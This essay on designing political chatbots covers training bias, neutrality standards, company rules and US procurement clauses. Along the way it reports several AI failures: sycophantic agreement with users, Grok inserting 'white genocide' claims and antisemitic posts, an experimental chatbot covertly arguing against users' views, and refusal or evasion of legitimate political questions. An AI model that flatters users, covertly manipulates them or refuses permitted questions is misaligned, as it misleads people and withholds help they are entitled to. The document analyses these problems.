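# Designing political chatbots that disagree respectfully, show uncertainty and do not favour the centre

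## What political chatbots are asked and why their answers matter

People ask general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok when the polls close, what a ballot measure would do, which side of a dispute has its facts right and, sometimes, whom to vote for. In a Pew Research Center survey, about half of American adults reported using chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they search for information with them (cited in McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

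Each of these chatbots runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict which words come next and then adjusted by its developer to hold a conversation. Its political answers mostly come from the training and from any other text the model is given before it replies, rather than from a script written in advance. Designers need to take the most care with the default answer, which is what a chatbot says when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for a particular slant or format. If a default answer is one-sided, the reader has no warning of it, as they would if they had requested a one-sided speech.

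### How a chatbot comes to have a political manner

A model first learns from its training text which arguments usually accompany which topics and which words people use for them, and that text is not an even sample of political opinion. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the think tank Brookings, gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots in 2025 and found that the mainstream ones, when they answered at all, mostly leaned left. It points to the weight in the training data of Wikipedia and of Reddit, whose users lean left. Brookings concedes that the quizzes are a rough measure. Grok came out well to the right of its earlier results on one of them and as an "establishment liberal" on the other.

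Next, human raters, or another model that stands in for them, compare possible answers and mark the better one, and further training shifts the model towards answers that score well. The chatbot thus adopts the raters' preferences about tone, caution and fairness. This stage, which developers call fine-tuning, can also change particular opinions quickly. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it replied "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, called the response idiotic and promised a fix by morning. The next day's version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates". Brookings thinks fine-tuning is the most likely cause of Grok's wider move to the right.

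Raters also like to hear that they are right, and this produces sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on chatbot design, describes an experiment in which sycophantic chatbots endorsed users' beliefs and opinions almost 50% more than other people did when judging the same situations. Users trusted the agreeable chatbots more and preferred them. Training on user approval alone will therefore tend to make a chatbot agree more, whether or not the user is correct.

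A chatbot's answers also depend on its system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before every conversation. A company can rewrite the prompt in minutes, and users often cannot see it. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite the episode to illustrate a common fear that a company could steer millions of people by changing a system prompt or a training procedure.

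Many chatbots also search the web and base their replies on what they find. Search can change the facts in a reply without changing its political leaning. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, repeatedly cited the same few conservative outlets in the Brookings test and still scored left of centre on both quizzes. Bad sources do more damage to factual information. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), a Washington Post article, analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots wrote for addresses in every US county. The guides contained frequent errors, often because the chatbot had relied on an inaccurate website that looked machine-written. ChatGPT gave one Missouri address a US Senate race that was not on the ballot.

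The last influence is what the chatbot has stored about the user. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) set up ChatGPT accounts for two invented people. They never mentioned a party and supplied only each person's views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, either as written instructions or through conversations that ChatGPT saved to its memory. They then asked eight questions on other subjects, each in a new session. The answers followed the politics that the views implied, with "economy" and "local" appearing more often for the Republican-sounding user and "democracy" and "global" more often for the Democratic-sounding one. The study is small and the model, GPT-4o, is now old, but it gives designers reason to doubt that two people who type the same question receive the same default answer. A tester with a fresh account would not see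 the difference.

### What people ask

Most political use of chatbots is less heated than the public argument about them suggests. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) sorted 4.3 million real conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them. The definition was broad enough to include a question about a benefits form as well as one about a president. Among the political messages, 64.7% sought information or an explanation, 13.0% asked for help with writing, and 11.8% asked the chatbot to summarise, translate or otherwise process a document. Opinion and argument made up 9.4%. The conversations come from three public collections and are not a random sample of users. In the collection of conversations that people had chosen to share by public link, opinion and argument made up a quarter of political messages.

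For a designer it helps to divide the requests by what a good answer would look like.

People ask chatbots for facts about a vote, such as whether they can still register by mail. The correct answer depends on the state and the date. States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on routine questions like this before the 2026 midterms and found the responses incomplete and inconsistent, though accuracy was improving.

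**Explanation of a policy.** A user might ask, "Why do the parties disagree about how to bring down unemployment?" *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) analysed 397 chatbot conversations about issues such as crime, air quality and unemployment, and measured people's knowledge and confidence before and after. People's confidence rose more when explanation made up more of the chatbot's text. Their gains in knowledge depended on how hard they were thinking during the conversation. These are correlations, but they suggest that a good explanation can make a passive reader more confident without making them much better informed.

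**"Who is right?"** A user gives the chatbot a claim and asks whether it is true: "My brother says crime has doubled since the last election. Is he right?" In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, roughly 24% said they use chatbots to check something they saw online or heard from someone. Sycophancy is a particular danger here because the wording often reveals the answer the user hopes for.

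**Drafting an argument.** A user who types "Write a letter to my council member against the new bike lanes" is asking for one side only, and the chatbot does nothing wrong by providing it. Whether the chatbot is fair depends on how that letter compares with the one it would write for a supporter of the bike lanes. About 8% of Verasight's respondents said they use chatbots to gather material to win an argument.

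**Voting advice.** The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in the Los Angeles mayoral primary who wanted to keep the Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the top two places. The voter asked Claude for strategic options. Claude linked to voter guides, described the races, and recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a council member, Nithya Raman. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman both advanced. Such help can save time. The New Republic, reporting on the same trend, describes a Baltimore man who once spent about 20 hours researching a ballot and needed only one with Claude's summaries. But the Los Angeles recommendation depended on the voter's preferences and on a forecast of how other people would vote, which is easy to get wrong.

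### How common political use is, and what it can do

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 US adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, 12% to find out how to vote, 10% to find out how to register, and 10% to decide whom to vote for.

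Survey results vary, largely because the questions differ. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey in which two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information, a wider category than candidates and ballot issues. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* presents a Change Research survey from May in which 15% of voters said they were likely to learn about candidates from a chatbot and 68% from news articles. Only a minority of voters use chatbots as a source, and most of those who do probably use other sources too.

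Velez and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude in the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterms. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. A designer who prepares only for requests for voting recommendations would miss nearly all political conversations. Even a small share of chatbot use can amount to many messages. According to Zu, OpenAI reported 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025, and 1% of that is 180 million.

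Whether the answers change anyone's mind depends heavily on how the conversation starts. Velez and colleagues assigned 3,160 registered voters to different versions of a chatbot they had built. The subject was universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. One group's chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against the user's existing view whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary version, then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. When opinion was measured as a vote on a ballot proposal, the open conversation moved it by 21 percentage points. The eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero on that measure, and four in ten people in that group never encountered the topic.

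The 21 points are close to a best case for persuasion, because the researchers measured the change straight after the conversation, on an issue where few people hold firm views, with a chatbot told to persuade. A side experiment in the same study was closer to ordinary answers. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot told either to present a more positive view of it or to weigh the pros and cons evenly. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. So a tilt can matter even when the chatbot does not openly try to persuade, provided that the conversation is really about the subject. Default answers on politics have to work in conversations of that kind.

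### What a good answer has to do

A political chatbot should correct claims that the evidence does not support, whoever makes them. Where informed people disagree, it should set out the competing views so that each side would recognise its own. It should show how sure anyone can be, and disagree with the user without contempt. AI companies and the US government have written their own rules on political neutrality, which only partly overlap with these aims.

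If a developer tries to achieve all of this by training the chatbot to offend nobody, one likely result is false balance, which means presenting a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as equally credible. For example, a chatbot that says "experts are divided" on whether vaccines cause autism avoids offending users who believe they do, but it misinforms people about the evidence.

The other result is harder to notice. Suppose one user wants capital punishment abolished and another wants it for every murder. The chatbot tells both that the sensible course is to reserve execution for the very worst crimes. Perhaps neither user complains, but this moderate answer is a political position like the other two. It assumes that the state may kill prisoners, which the first user denies, and the chatbot gives no reason for that assumption. Brookings, drawing on work from Stanford, points out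 that moderate positions are political perspectives too. Centrist drift is a tendency of answers, or of the users who read them, to move towards the political middle without evidence to justify the move. How far current chatbots show it has to be measured. The middle position may be right on a given question, but it needs the same support as any other.

An American user asks a chatbot, "How high should the minimum wage be?" The user doesn't name a party, state or industry. The system prompt doesn't mention politics and the chatbot's memory is empty, so it gives its default answer. If one candidate has proposed $10 and another $20, the chatbot could reply "$15" just by averaging the two, without considering the effects on workers, employers or prices.

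## Choosing a standard of fairness

Designers need a standard of fairness before they can judge complaints about a chatbot's answers. For example, answering "$15" to the minimum wage question may look fair because it is halfway between the two candidates' positions, but voters who want no legal minimum or one of $25 would disagree. "Be neutral" is too vague a standard because people use "neutral" to mean several things that can conflict.

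### Neutrality of aim, procedure and effect

Political philosophers worked out the main distinctions while writing about governments, and they carry over to chatbots fairly well.

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) quotes a version of neutrality of aim from the philosopher John Rawls, in which the state does nothing intended to favour one "comprehensive doctrine" over another. A comprehensive doctrine is a person's overall view of life and of right and wrong. By analogy, a chatbot is neutral in this sense if nobody who built, trained or instructed it meant its answers to help one side.

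A chatbot is procedurally neutral if it applies the same tests to every claim and request when producing answers, whoever benefits. One form of procedural neutrality is even-handedness, which means giving opposing political views the same depth, care and quality of help.

A chatbot would have neutrality of effect if its answers left each side with the same amount of support that side would have had without them.

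Suppose a challenger for mayor claims burglaries have risen by a third, the incumbent claims they have fallen, and the police figures show a fall. A user asks who is right, and the chatbot answers that burglaries fell. The developer has no stake in the race and the chatbot checked both claims against the same figures, so the answer is neutral in aim and procedure. But it hurts the challenger, so it is not neutral in effect. The developer could reduce the harm by training the chatbot to call the figures "complicated". The effect would then be more even, but only because the chatbot held the challenger's claim to a lower standard.

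A chatbot can also fail on procedure even when everyone means well. If the people who rated its practice answers happened to prefer essays in favour of rent control, it may write a polished speech for a tenants' group and a weak one for landlords.

### Why neutrality of effect is out of reach

Rawls thought it was futile for governments to try to be neutral in their effects. Dai and Xiao (2025) summarise the reasoning in *Embracing Contradiction*: a society's educational institutions inevitably skew its social climate. If a school teaches children about their legal right to leave a religion, some religions will probably lose members, even if no teacher wants that. Joseph Raz, another political philosopher, similarly argued that no government can avoid influencing which ideals people will adopt in future, because any serious political morality makes some ways of life easier to follow and others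 harder.

The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that millions of people consult. If it tells them how a tax works, some will like the tax more and others less. Researchers can measure how far a conversation moves opinion, as Velez and colleagues did for universal basic income, but they need a baseline to judge whether that movement departs from neutrality. The baseline could be the user's opinion before the conversation, or the opinion they would have formed from a newspaper or a perfectly informed friend. The user's earlier opinion is a strange baseline if it rested on a false belief.

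### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They go further than Rawls and Raz by arguing that no AI system can fully achieve it.

Their conceptual argument is that the ideal of neutrality already favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility, which some political movements reject. No point on the political spectrum is neutral, not even the middle. Staying silent also tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. For example, a chatbot that refuses to discuss candidates in a local election leaves the better-known one with an advantage.

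They add that nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. Their other arguments are technical. Language models pick up biases from training data and raters, and because they choose their words partly at random, a model that is balanced on average can still give one user a slanted answer.

The argument about tolerance shows that neutrality depends on values, but people who disagree about taxes may still share those values. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge the alternative view that a limited neutrality may be possible among people who accept tolerance as a starting point. Under this neutrality, nobody justifies a political principle by claiming that one way of life is superior. The argument about confirmation is weaker for procedure than for aim or effect. An assessor cannot observe a developer's intentions,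 but can make the same request from two opposing positions and compare the answers, a test known as paired prompts.

### Eight ways to approximate it

Fisher and colleagues describe eight techniques for getting closer to neutrality in a single answer, the whole system or the market, each of which has drawbacks.

| Level | Technique | What happens | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | The user gets no help, even with something as important as their legal rights |
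| Answer | Avoidance | The chatbot gives related information but no direct answer | It can frustrate or confuse the user, and the facts it picks may carry a slant |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | The chatbot presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide what is reasonable; answers grow long; weak claims can gain credibility |
| Answer | Output transparency | The chatbot gives a slanted answer and labels it as slanted | The content can still mislead or persuade |
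| System | Uniform neutrality | The chatbot treats all users and similar topics alike | Answers ignore personal circumstances that matter |
| System | Reflective neutrality | The chatbot mirrors each user's politics | It can reinforce users' biases, and personal versions take computing power and storage |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the chatbot's known leanings and their sources | The leanings remain and still influence people |
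| Market | Neutrality through diversity | Chatbots with different leanings compete | Users meet contradictory answers, and unsafe or misleading systems can spread |

Avoidance can easily introduce a new bias. If a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools, a chatbot might reply that the current share is 30%. The figure may be correct, but a reader can take it as an endorsement of the current share. This would be a form of status quo bias, or favouring a policy because it already exists. Refusal can also introduce bias. A chatbot that refuses one party's requests more often than the other's is biased overall, even if each refusal looks cautious.

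Under uniform neutrality, a chatbot should give about the same answer whatever information it has about the user. Fisher and colleagues write this as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), where M is the chatbot's answer to question x, and K and L are two different sets of information about the user. Reflective neutrality is the direct opposite, because it makes the answer depend on that information. This may be harmless for matters of taste, but mirroring the user on factual questions amounts to sycophancy.

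The formal condition for neutrality through diversity is that different chatbots' answers to the same question vary by more than some threshold. Chatbots could meet this condition by giving a wide range of false answers. This kind of neutrality would also do little for someone who uses only one chatbot, or for anyone while most chatbots lean the same way.

Labels have limits as well. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would show a system's leanings on each dimension, such as economic and social, with separate labels for different countries and languages. But they also cite evidence that biased models influence people's political decisions even when those people know about the bias.

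Someone still has to decide which technique to use for each question. A fixed decision tree can be inspected and works well for "Where can I vote?", but it works less well for "Is climate change caused by human activity?", where designers may disagree about which branch applies. Choosing techniques according to users' preferences is more flexible, but majorities may then decide which techniques are used for minorities.

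A small test by Fisher and colleagues shows how much depends on which technique is considered right for each kind of question. They put several kinds of question to models that are now old and recorded the technique used in each answer. GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3% of political opinion questions, as the researchers wanted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more cautious. On questions from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where the researchers wanted a direct answer, it gave several views 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether human rights are open to debate, which the researchers decided themselves. They also used GPT-4o to classify the answers, and a human check of a small sample found 75% agreement.

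### Does impossibility count against trying?

Raz argues that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and Fisher and colleagues adopt this view. For example, a referee who makes one bad call in a match is less biased than one who makes ten. Claims to approximate neutrality can therefore be meaningful even if full neutrality is impossible.

Dai and Xiao strengthen this reply with a comparison from research on fair prediction. Mathematicians have proved that three common measures of fairness between groups cannot all hold exactly unless the predictions are perfect or the groups have the same underlying rates. But Bell and colleagues, whose work Dai and Xiao cite, allowed small gaps and found many models that came close on all three measures, using 18 real datasets. The measures therefore conflict less in practice than the proof alone suggests.

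The comparison with fairness in prediction has limits. Anyone can calculate measures of predictive fairness from the same data, but there is no agreed baseline for measuring neutrality of effect. A chatbot also cannot move closer to uniform and reflective neutrality at the same time, because uniform neutrality requires the same answer for everyone, while reflective neutrality requires different answers for different people. A promise to "approximate neutrality" therefore commits a developer to very little unless it specifies which kind.

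Dai and Xiao recommend keeping several conflicting measures and deciding how much inconsistency to accept, because each measure captures something that some group cares about. This is sensible for a chatbot. They also argue that training on conflicting goals makes models more robust, but their examples come from areas such as image analysis, so a designer should not count on that benefit for political answers.

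Developers have good reason not to promise a chatbot free of all bias, since building one is impossible, but that does not justify tolerating a measurable gap between the help that conservatives and progressives receive.

### What the developers have written down

OpenAI set a more ambitious goal in October 2025, writing that "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction." A press report, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objected that the company never defined bias. OpenAI instead tested for particular behaviours, such as speaking as if ChatGPT had political opinions, amplifying a user's emotional language, and covering contested topics from one side. An assessor can at least observe these behaviours, which makes them more useful than the stated goal.

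OpenAI's fuller rules are in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The latest version, announced on October 29, 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the earlier political rules are probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants.

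Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution that it uses in training Claude. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced the current approach in January. *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, generally favours good judgement over strict rules, and its passage on politics is a single paragraph of defaults.

Anthropic and OpenAI have similar aims for how their chatbots handle opinions. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to avoid offering unsolicited political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the defaults in OpenAI's first Model Spec. Taken literally, that default would rule out correcting a false belief. OpenAI's later principle of seeking the truth together with the user leaves more room for correction.

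Both companies put accuracy ahead of comfort. Askell and Carlsmith ask for factual accuracy and comprehensiveness on politically sensitive topics. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists rules from the earlier version of the spec, including assuming an objective point of view and not lying.

A contested question is one on which informed people disagree because the evidence is unsettled or their values differ. On such questions, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to try to represent several perspectives, use neutral terms where possible, and give the best case for most viewpoints when asked. OpenAI's earlier rules also had the model present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. A separate rule barred it from helping with targeted manipulation of political views.

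These rules leave much to the model's judgment. Under Claude's constitution, the duty to present several views applies where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, so Claude must first judge whether there is a consensus, which is often what people are arguing about. The phrase "most viewpoints" implies that some do not deserve a best case, and Claude must decide which. Businesses that deploy Claude can also change these defaults. OpenAI's new Model Spec has a subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what a user wants. Anyone applying such a rule must decide whether a remembered opinion about guns may change an answer about the economy, as one did in Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's experiment.

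Where full neutrality is unavailable or undesirable, Askell and Carlsmith aim for value judgements that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders can feel reasonably comfortable with". This standard is reasonable for a product used by millions of people, but it could favour familiar, moderate positions over unpopular ones that have better arguments.

Other developers have published different political rules. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after the "white genocide" episode. In July 2025 it added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, then removed it within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages. The instruction required evidence, but it encouraged only one sort of claim. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to articulate both sides of a contentious issue without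 favouring either. This is a procedural rule, though many issues have more than two sides. In 2024 Google chose to have Gemini refuse some election questions.

### What the US government requires

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The White House budget director repeats them in his guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements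 unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The ban on building in judgements concerns what the developer intends. If a model unintentionally picks up a political lean from Reddit posts, the developer has arguably not broken the ban.

Vought turned the principles into purchasing rules in December 2025. Agencies must put them into new contracts for language models and, where practical, into existing ones. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its risks, guidance for users, and a way to report biased outputs. For more sensitive uses, an agency can also ask about system prompts, the results of paired-prompt tests, and any changes made to satisfy another government's regulations. Agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end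 the contract.

The Department of Energy's standard contract clause, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), goes further by covering default answers whether or not anyone intended a slant. Unless the user requests a particular perspective, those answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Read literally, this is close to neutrality of effect and conflicts with the clause's accuracy requirement, because a correct answer about vaccines and autism disadvantages the view that vaccines cause autism.

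The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, moved in the other direction after two rounds of comments. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares its drafts. In March 2026 the GSA proposed that contractors make "commercial efforts" to comply with the principles, and it named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. The June draft removed the example but required contractors to "ensure" compliance. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to the draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

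The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. The government can still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations, and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley, explains that formal rulemaking will follow. Vought's guidance is still in force. It lapses on December 11, 2027 unless the budget office extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence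 through unbiased AI principles*.

One objection to these rules is that they were never meant to be neutral. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said the order was mainly aimed at diversity, equity and inclusion. The reply is that the later texts are more general. Axios found that the guidance reads more like the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts, and that the word "woke" appears only in the order's title. This answers the complaint about wording, but officials still decide what counts as ideological when they run a test.

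A different problem, according to Hickok (2026), is that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and does little to scrutinise existing contracts. Government testing would reduce the reliance on self-evaluation, but under the June draft GSA could keep its test questions secret unless it cited biased AI as grounds for action against a contractor. That secrecy would make it hard for vendors to prepare. After the final clause softened the main duty, Will (2026) found in *'Hallelujah'* that some earlier commenters were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice.

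Fisher and colleagues raise a constitutional concern about regulation more broadly, because US courts treat companies' decisions about content as protected speech. The federal rules partly avoid this problem by covering only what the government buys, so they give ordinary ChatGPT users no rights.

The European Union's AI Act has no general requirement that chatbots be politically neutral, though it classes systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require content to uphold "core socialist values", an explicit duty to take a side.

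### Writing the standard down

These documents leave the choice of standard to the designer. Neutrality of procedure is the most defensible starting point for a general-purpose chatbot, because a developer can control it and an outsider can test it. Neutrality of aim is also worth requiring, but it does not rule out accidental bias. Effects are worth monitoring, since a large shift in users' opinions may reveal a slant that nobody noticed, but equal effects should not be the target. Some researchers prefer a standard based on what users think of the answers, such as maximum equal approval, under which opposing sides approve of the answers equally and as highly as possible.

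The designer should also record which users the standard is for. A position that is moderate in the United States may be radical in another country, and a chatbot for the general public needs stricter defaults than one a campaign openly set up to promote its candidate. The same document should list the exceptions, which will otherwise be left to the model or its raters. Typical exceptions are well-supported facts, which do not need an opposing view, and requests for a one-sided speech, which the chatbot should write equally well for either side.

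For the minimum wage question, the entry might say that the chatbot serves American adults of any party and holds every proposal, including no minimum wage, to the same test of evidence. It doesn't guess the user's politics. It may use the user's state, if known, to look up local wages and prices, but not to decide which arguments to present. The averaged answer of $15 fails this standard because if the second candidate raised the proposal from $20 to $30, the average would rise to $20 without any new evidence.

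## Separating facts, open evidence and values in a political question

A rule that well-supported facts need no opposing view only helps if the chatbot can tell which parts of a question are factual. At a Republican presidential debate in December 2007, the moderator asked how many candidates believed climate change was "a serious threat and caused by human activity". The blog post *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) recounts an objection from Max Boykoff, who studies news coverage of climate change, that this combined two questions. Scientists had already answered whether human activity caused climate change, but the seriousness of the threat was a matter of judgement. A candidate who accepted the science but thought the danger exaggerated could not answer accurately.

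### Taking the question apart

A chatbot can avoid this problem by splitting a question into claims before answering. Suppose a user writes, "The city should close Main Street to cars, because it would be safer and the shops wouldn't suffer."

The first step is to list the claims in the question, including any the user has left unstated. This user assumes that Main Street is dangerous now and that safety matters more than drivers' convenience. Unstated claims need particular care, because a chatbot can accept one just by answering the question. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tests for this by pairing loaded questions that assume a false political claim with direct questions about the same claim. A tester can then distinguish a chatbot that lacks the fact from one that answers the direct question correctly but still accepts the false claim in the loaded one. Listing the claims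 mainly helps the second kind.

The next step is to give each claim one of four labels:

- **Settled fact:** the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt. Police records show how many people were hurt on Main Street last year.
- **Unsettled evidence:** there is a true answer, but competent researchers still disagree about it. The effect of past street closures on shops may be like this.
- **Forecast:** the claim is about the future, including what a policy would do. Nobody has yet seen what closing Main Street does to its shops.
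- **Value judgement:** the claim is about what is good, fair or worth the cost, such as how much inconvenience to drivers a safer street justifies.

Words like "safe", "serious" and "affordable" also need splitting, because they combine a measurement with a standard. The number of injuries is a fact, but whether that number is too high is a value judgement.

Some factual claims also need rewording before anyone can check them. *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values* (1981), a book chapter on controversies over technology, explains that it is inherently difficult to show that something has no effect. In its example, a panel of judges hears a claim that five gallons of apple juice a year harms people, and the juice's defenders could never prove that it does no harm at all. "The shops wouldn't suffer" has the same problem, so the chatbot could reword it as a claim about size,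 such as "sales would fall by less than 5%".

The last step is to decide how many answers to give for each claim. A settled fact gets one, and most value judgements get several. For unsettled evidence, a single account is better than a paragraph for each side, which suggests an even split. The account should cover the range of findings, which way they lean and why researchers disagree. A forecast similarly gets one range, along with the conditions it depends on. The chatbot can then give a conditional answer to the user's overall question: "If you care most about preventing injuries, the evidence favours closing the street."

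Current models probably need the most checking on unsettled claims. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) gave three models passages about where parties stood in the 2025 German election and scored the answers for accuracy, impartiality and appropriate confidence. The average score was 97% with clear passages, 86% with the relevant evidence removed, 85% with that evidence made vague and 80% with a contradictory passage added. Evidence about a policy's effects is usually messier than evidence about a party's position, which is fairly simple to look up.

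### Three tests of whether a question is contested

Philosophers of education have long argued over a similar question about when a teacher should present one answer as correct. They call teaching "directive" if the teacher means to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false, and "non-directive" if not. Rucker (2021), in *The Logic of Modern Education and the Principle of Controversiality*, describes three tests for choosing between the two and reports that they lead to different conclusions and that none is generally accepted.

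Under the behavioural test, a question is controversial if people disagree about it. A poll can show whether they do, so the test is easy to apply, but the philosopher Robert Dearden complained that it "lets in too much". Tes' *How should we handle controversy in the classroom?* (2021) gives the example of William Latson, a Florida headteacher who lost his job after telling a parent he would stay neutral on whether the Holocaust happened because not everyone believes it did. The test would also treat a false belief as settled if almost everyone shared it.

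Under the political test, a teacher may teach the answer to a question if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as equal rights, settle it. The test works for "Should women have the vote?" but not for "What causes inflation?"

The epistemic test, which Michael Hand defends, is whether people can reasonably hold opposing views given the evidence and arguments. Both views must be "rationally defensible", according to *Reading Task Controversial Issue* (2026), a guide to one of Hand's papers, so disagreement alone is not enough. The test applies to moral questions as well as factual ones, so a teacher may teach that racial prejudice is wrong no matter how many people disagree.

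Whether humans are the main cause of recent global warming is an uncomfortable question for many on the right. It is open under the behavioural test, because many people say no. Under the epistemic test it is settled, and the answer is yes. The political test doesn't help, because no one can establish what warmed the atmosphere by appealing to public values.

The tests diverge in the same way on whether nuclear power kills more people than coal for the same amount of electricity. This question is uncomfortable for many on the left, where opposition to nuclear power has often been strongest. People disagree, but the evidence clearly shows that coal kills far more, mainly through air pollution, even if the count includes Chernobyl and Fukushima. A chatbot should answer both questions directly, without treating either answer as if it settled policy. Someone can accept the figures on nuclear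 deaths and still oppose new plants because they are expensive, or because a rare disaster seems worse to them than a steady number of deaths.

The political and epistemic tests can give different answers on questions of value. The US Constitution protects most hateful speech, so a teacher using the political test could treat its legality as settled. But Germany punishes incitement to hatred, and there are serious arguments for both approaches, so the question is still open under the epistemic test.

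The epistemic test is the best of the three for a chatbot, because the other two can make an answer depend on how many people believe something or on what a particular country has already decided. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, rejects Hand's two main arguments for the test and defends a narrower version that covers only claims where a mistaken belief would have serious consequences. That version still covers much of what people ask chatbots about politics, such as whether a vaccine is safe or a voter is eligible. Hand defended the test again in *Revisited* (2025).

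A more practical worry is that the person applying the test will get it wrong. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020), a reply to Hand, warns that teachers may mistake a controversial moral standard for an uncontroversial one and so indoctrinate their pupils. A chatbot could repeat such a mistake in millions of conversations. Designers should therefore require a stronger case for having a chatbot give one answer to a moral question than for having it present several.

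The behavioural test is still useful as a warning. If a poll shows wide disagreement, the chatbot should check whether experts disagree too. The philosopher Emily Robertson, whose work the U.S. Intellectual History Blog summarises, separates disputes between experts and much of the public from disputes solely among experts. Where experts largely agree, as on the cause of global warming, the chatbot should give their answer and explain the evidence, since many readers will doubt the answer.

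### Sorting the minimum wage question

"The minimum wage should be raised" contains at least five claims, about jobs, pay, poverty, prices and fairness.

The experts disagree most about the effect on jobs. Economists often summarise it as an own-wage elasticity, the percentage change in a group's employment divided by the percentage change in its pay. *Own-Wage Elasticity* (Dube and Zipperer, 2024) collected estimates from 88 studies. The median among the 72 published in academic journals was −0.13. At that elasticity, if a higher minimum wage raised a group's pay by 10%, its employment would fall by 1.3%. Job losses would therefore cancel about $13 of every $100 in potential extra earnings. Estimates published since 2010 tend to be closer to zero.

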